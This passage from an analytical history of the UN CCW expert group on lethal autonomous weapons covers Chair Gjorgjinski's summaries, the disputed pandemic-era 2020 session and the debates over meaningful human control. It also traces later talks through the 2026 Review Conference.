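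In the mandate, the members also asked the Group to consider the legal, technological and military aspects of every agenda item, "bearing in mind ethical considerations", and recommended that delegations include experts in all three fields. They appointed Kārkliņš to chair the Group in 2020 and left the choice of a chair for 2021 to their next meeting.

### The Chair's summary

Gjorgjinski's summary has three parts. The first gives the background to the year's work. The second covers the debates, starting where the Group's agreed conclusions end. The third, "A Way Forward", contains his proposals.

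He sorted the year's material by how much delegates agreed on it. Four paragraphs of the Group's official report had consensus "as worded", one each on IHL, the characteristics of the weapons, the human element and military uses. The paragraph after each of these listed points that needed more work. He put ideas that delegates had discussed without reaching consensus in the second part of his summary. His lists of agreed and unfinished paragraphs do not include the paragraph on policy options.

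The Group did not reach consensus on creating separate legal, technological and military work streams. Many delegations liked the idea but could not agree on the details, so the Group instead set aside some of its official days for each aspect. Acheson reports that earlier drafts suggested subjects for each stream, but that these were removed on the Tuesday night of the August session.

This sorting helped the next chair by showing which sentences were safe to build on. It is less useful as a record of support, because Gjorgjinski attributed views to "many", "several" or "some" delegations without naming states, so a reader cannot tell how many governments held each view.

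The third part is the closest the official documents come to his own views. In it he gave the vague phrase in the mandate a more definite meaning. The normative side would set limits on the "acceptable types and degrees of autonomy" in the critical functions, based on the human element and taking account of the circumstances in which people use force. The operational side would consist of good practices for designing, deploying and using weapons lawfully within those limits.

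He left open how to draw the limits, and added "if possible". But earlier in the summary he had described two approaches. States could call for direct human control and list specific exceptions, or call for "meaningful" human control and list specific prohibitions.

If direct control were the rule, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot would need an exception. Under the second approach, the gun would be acceptable unless it was on the prohibited list, provided that the crew's power to switch it on and off and restrict its field of fire counted as meaningful control. The second approach therefore shifts the burden from states that want a new weapon to those that want to stop one.

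His proposal included good practice, which was all that some states wanted, but tied it to limits that some of those states did not want. It also avoided saying whether the limits would be legally binding.

Gjorgjinski also suggested that the Group spend two-fifths of its official days on legal, technological and military work in 2020 and three-fifths on the framework in 2021, with "the final one-fifth focused solely on negotiation". The first two shares add up to the whole, so the negotiating time must fall within the 2021 share. With a total of 20 days, the Group would spend eight days on expert work in 2020. In 2021 it would spend eight days on the framework and four solely on negotiation, which is twice the length of the August session.

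The members' decision did not fully match his plan. With ten days fixed for 2020, a 20-day total would leave ten for 2021, two fewer than he wanted. His proportions would fit a 25-day total exactly, with ten days in the first year and fifteen in the second. The members did not adopt his sequence either, since their mandate applied the legal, technological and military aspects to every agenda item in both years.

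### Speaking for himself

Most of the record of Gjorgjinski's views on autonomous weapons is official. An exception is his conversation with Vladimir Radunović for a DiploFoundation course. Digital Watch's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2024) presents it in a machine-generated transcript that contains errors. Gjorgjinski said that images of killer robots were useful for starting a conversation but oversimplified the subject. He also said that the Group had avoided the problem of defining the weapons by discussing their characteristics instead.

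Gjorgjinski thought that continued discussion, or a norm such as meaningful human control, could sometimes keep peace and stability without a treaty. He also worried about making rules too early. In international law a specific rule generally takes precedence over a general one, so a state might argue that anything a new treaty did not forbid must be legal. A treaty written before states understood the technology could therefore open "grey zones" for others to exploit.

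The risk is real, but drafters can reduce it by stating in the treaty that the general law still applies to whatever the treaty does not cover, as the Martens clause already does for the law of war. Waiting is also risky, because rules are harder to agree once armed forces depend on the weapons. Austria had told the General Assembly in 2019 that states should regulate these weapons before they were "overtaken by facts on the ground".

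Gjorgjinski was more concerned about a gap between the UN's different talks. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so the Group did not deal with autonomy in nuclear forces or in software that operates only in cyberspace. He described a program that detects an attack and responds without human approval. It might only block the attack, or trace the source and strike back, or even attack parts of its own network that it identified as compromised. States do not agree on when a cyber operation amounts to war, and he feared that such a program could cause an unplanned escalation. He said the subject had hardly come up in the UN's separate talks on cyber security, apart from one mention in a chair's summary.

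## The 2020 session, its disputed status and what followed

The Group planned two five-day sessions for 2020, starting on 22 June and 10 August, with Kārkliņš in the chair. The pandemic prevented both. Kārkliņš had asked states to explain in writing how they understood the eleven guiding principles and applied them at home. These national commentaries became the Group's main work until it could meet.

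The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) answered his request on 20 May. It welcomed the chance for states to set out their views, but objected that the principles were meant only to guide the deliberations, not to be an end in themselves. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives 1 August as the deadline. Several governments missed it, and the American commentary is dated 1 September.

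Gjorgjinski replaced Kārkliņš in late August, as the letter of 27 August records. Kārkliņš's "commonalities" paper, which drew together what the commentaries had in common, is dated slightly later (1 September in UNODA's list, 15 September in Reaching Critical Will's), but it was still his work. The US delegation credited Kārkliņš with both the paper and the idea of the commentaries, and he presented the paper to the Group on 23 September as a former chair.

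The paper has six points of agreement, which Bruun summarises:

- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.
- Each state needs national measures to ensure that its forces can use such weapons lawfully.
- Legal reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the new technology.
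- The CCW is still the appropriate framework for the subject.

Most of this was already in the 2019 principles. The third point matters most, although it is only an agreement that a question was still open.

States disagreed about what the principles were for. Finland and France thought governments could now put them into practice nationally, while the Non-Aligned Movement thought they needed further work. This disagreement affects whether much of the remaining work falls to defence ministries or the Group still has rules to write. According to Bruun, the most divisive subjects were how to ensure compliance with the law, how to prevent a gap in accountability, and how much human involvement a weapon needs.

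Sources differ on the number of commentaries. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, counts 30 submissions from states and the Red Cross before the September meeting, excluding those from campaigners. However, it lists 31: 28 from individual states, one from the Non-Aligned Movement, one from a group of nine states and one from the Red Cross. Austria, Brazil and Germany each submitted their own paper and also signed the nine-state paper.

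In *Autonomous weapons*, Article 36 found "much useful material" in the 30 state commentaries it had seen. Its main concern was that someone who activates one of these weapons does not know exactly when, where or what it will strike. It therefore welcomed proposals to limit the time, place and targets of an attack. It was more cautious about technical safeguards such as recall and self-destruction, which many states favoured. This caution seems right, because recall helps only if somebody notices in time that the weapon is about to hit the wrong target.

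### The argument over the format

Most states, including France and the United States, wanted to keep meeting online or in a mixed format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and gaps in technical capacity. Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. In *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that Russia had suggested waiting until 2021.

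The practical objections were reasonable. A session that opens at ten in Geneva opens at four in the morning in Caracas. A delegate on a poor connection cannot easily object to a sentence before the chair moves on, which matters a great deal under a consensus rule. But waiting was also risky, because the Group had to finish its recommendations before the Review Conference in December 2021, and nobody knew when travel would be safe.

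The Group eventually agreed to meet in a mixed format for five days in September and five in November. Each delegation could have one person in the room, and others could join remotely in all six UN languages. This addressed one of the French complaints about the informal meetings of 2019. A week before the September session, Reaching Critical Will's *September E-News* (2020) still warned that the procedural dispute might postpone it again.

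The session ran from 21 to 25 September. Representatives of 56 states took part, including Egypt, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. Earlier meetings had drawn about 90 states on average, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020). The campaign thought attendance had most likely fallen because registration had opened only days before the session.

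Its list of participants also gives some support to earlier concerns about access. The only African states on it are Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and South Africa. Mauritius had sent a commentary but is not listed. But African delegations had also been largely absent in March 2019, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela all took part despite their objections, but Russia stayed away.

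### What moved in September

Gjorgjinski kept the five subjects from 2019, and the Group added a sixth, on consensus recommendations for the "normative and operational framework". He also restored the general statements he had left out the year before. The Group took no decisions.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* records an exchange on the Wednesday about his proposal for informal consultations and "friends of the chair", delegates who lead part of the work on a chair's behalf. Bruun reports that he also suggested separate legal, technological and military work streams, an idea that had failed in 2019. The work streams were not set up in 2020 either.

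The clearest change was in vocabulary. The phrase "human control" had dropped out of the Group's report a year earlier, but Human Rights Watch later counted at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke, or just under two-thirds, using it at the 2020 session. France was among them, although it had objected to the phrase in August 2019. At least 16 of the 30 spoke of "meaningful" human control. During the session, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had put the share of states using the phrase at three-quarters or more in a *Statement on Commonalities*.

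India, Japan and the Netherlands all spoke of meaningful human control but opposed starting treaty negotiations, so the count does not measure support for a treaty. The United Kingdom and the United States preferred the term "human–machine teaming".

States also said more about what control would involve. Austria, France, Germany, Sweden and others supported limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. Ireland, citing the nine-state paper, said such limits should ensure that decisions made at the planning stage, including legal assessments, still hold while the weapon is operating. Principle (c) had left this problem unsolved. The proposal still sets no maximum duration, but the commander who sends a weapon to search for radars for six hours would have to show that the judgement about civilians was likely to remain valid for all six.

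Chile tried to list the points on which states agreed. Its list included the need for legally binding rules and the applicability of IHL, international criminal law, human rights law and the Martens clause. Most states welcomed the attempt to find consensus, but not all agreed with the contents. States did not agree on binding rules. France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called moves towards a treaty "premature", while Austria, Chile and Costa Rica wanted negotiations to begin.

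More than 65 CCW members had endorsed group statements calling for a treaty, and China proposed following the example of the CCW protocol that preemptively banned blinding lasers. But the states that wanted a treaty still needed Russia's agreement, and Bruun points out that because Russia was absent, nobody could assume it shared even the general wish to move forward.

The day after the session ended, Austria's foreign minister invited all states to a meeting on the subject in Vienna in 2021. Bruun saw this as a possible sign that discussions outside the CCW would become more important.

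### "No official status"

The Group was due to meet again on 2–6 November, and the High Contracting Parties on 11–13 November, but neither meeting took place. Reaching Critical Will attributes the postponement of the Group's session to the pandemic. Human Rights Watch adds that Russia had objected to the September meeting's mixed format and denied that the meeting was official, and that the resulting dispute contributed to the postponement.

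Both explanations can be true. Health restrictions made it hard to meet in person, and the dispute over the format hindered the alternatives. Bruun writes that some states, Russia in particular, "may have" deliberately exploited the argument over formalities to halt the process. This is plausible, given Russia's resistance to more meeting days in 2019, but Russia's motives are not on record.

Losing the annual meeting did more damage than losing the Group's own week, because the members had left the choice of a chair and the number of meeting days for 2021 to the annual meeting. In its year-end review, *Adapting in the 2020 pandemic* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said the talks had come to "a complete standstill", with no chair and no dates for 2021. States settled both in writing in April 2021.

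That same month, in a paper dated 13 April and quoted by Human Rights Watch, Russia insisted that the September meeting had "no official status". Russia had a point, since under the consensus rule a large majority cannot normally impose a procedure on a state that objects. But Bruun reports that the Group had agreed to the mixed format, and the September documents include an adopted agenda and programme of work. If a state could cancel a meeting afterwards because it had stayed away, it would have more power to block the Group by staying away than by attending.

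UN records partly support each side. The UN secretariat numbered the 2020 papers in the Group's official series, but the table in UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* has "No report due to COVID-19" in place of that year's report.

There was no decision for Russia to annul, so the practical stakes were small and mainly concerned whether anyone could cite the week's discussion as the work of the Group. The Group met for 20 days in 2021, so the two-year total was 25 days if the September 2020 session counted and 20, the number Russia had wanted in 2019, if it did not.

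### The Chairperson's Summary

Gjorgjinski's Chairperson's Summary, working paper CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.7, is dated 19 April 2021, six days after the Russian paper. Like his 2019 summary, it did not need anyone's consent. There was no official report for the year, so it was the chair's only account of the discussions as a whole.

He drew on governments' written submissions as well as the September debate for his summary. This made the dispute over the meeting's status less of a problem for the summary, because governments had submitted their papers whether or not the meeting was official. It also let him include the views of Russia, which had submitted a commentary.

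The passages that Human Rights Watch quotes are more definite about the human role than anything the Group had adopted. Gjorgjinski wrote that the use of force "must reflect human agency and human intention", and that humans must make the judgements needed to authorise it. He also wrote that operators and commanders must know enough about a weapon to be confident that it will work as intended "in a particular attack". This is stricter than principle (c), which uses the looser phrase "operational context".

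Other passages repeat points from his 2019 summary, such as the limits on a weapon's duration and range and the warning about biased data.

His most important finding was that many delegations believed international humanitarian law already demands "human control, involvement or judgement" when armed forces use weapons. He also saw "an emerging consensus" that nobody could lawfully use fully autonomous weapons "beyond human control".

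The first statement is broad because of the word "or". A state that wants an operator able to stop the weapon can agree with it, and so can one that only wants a commander to think carefully before launch. Support for it was still weaker than the wording suggests. Later in 2021 France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued that human involvement is not an explicit requirement of IHL, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. These states could still think the requirement is implicit, but it is hard to base a rule on an implicit requirement when several major military powers do not want to make it explicit.

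The second statement is safer because it covers much less. Few governments would defend a weapon that no one can control. In the difficult cases, someone has some control, such as choosing the area and the hours, and states disagree about whether that is enough. The finding would probably not cover the radar weapon.

### How Human Rights Watch used the finding

Human Rights Watch published *Areas of Alignment* in August 2021, shortly before the Group's next official session. The organization wanted to show that states were converging on a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Areas of Alignment* cites Gjorgjinski's "emerging consensus" in its section on prohibitions, next to Chile's call for a ban on weapons "that cannot be controlled by humans".

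Human Rights Watch says that the summary "did not take a stand on a prohibition", but the placement of the finding suggests that it supports one. That support is limited, because Gjorgjinski was describing what states thought existing law already rules out. An opponent of a treaty can accept every word and conclude that no new ban is necessary, which is close to what Russia had argued in 2019. A campaigner can make a good argument that a treaty would make the prohibition explicit and harder to evade, but that argument is not evidence that states agree on a ban.

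Human Rights Watch also argues that requiring meaningful human control is "effectively equivalent" to prohibiting systems that lack it. This is logically correct, but the two differ politically because a government may support human control as military policy or good practice without accepting a binding rule that others could accuse it of breaking.

Its largest claim is that a majority of CCW members agreed on the need for a new treaty. Only 46 states spoke in September, and the convention had 125 members, so the claim depends on the group statements, which more than 65 members had endorsed. That is a narrow majority, and it includes states that took no part in the meeting.

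The report is more convincing on what human control involves. At least 12 states had stressed that people must understand how a weapon works, and at least 13 had objected to using autonomous weapons against people. States that disagreed about a treaty could agree on some of these points.

### After Gjorgjinski's chairmanship

Under Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the Group failed to agree on substantive recommendations in 2021. Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, kept "human control" out of the text. India, Turkey and the United States wanted any political declaration to stay close to past agreements such as the guiding principles, while Austria, Brazil and others thought a declaration that merely repeated them would be too weak. Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate. The final report made no recommendation on a future mandate, according to UNA-UK, a British association that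 supports the UN.

Pecsteen then issued his own summary. Its possible elements for consensus included a duty to ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

Later mandates continued the talks, and from 2024 the Group worked on a draft text under Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. He also reported on the discussions "under his sole authority" in a *Chair's summary* (2024). That work ended on 5 September 2026 with a report that was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), although a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

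The Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026 and ended early on the 21st, after an all-night session. More than 100 states had pushed for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), drafting will continue until 2028, and the Group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.
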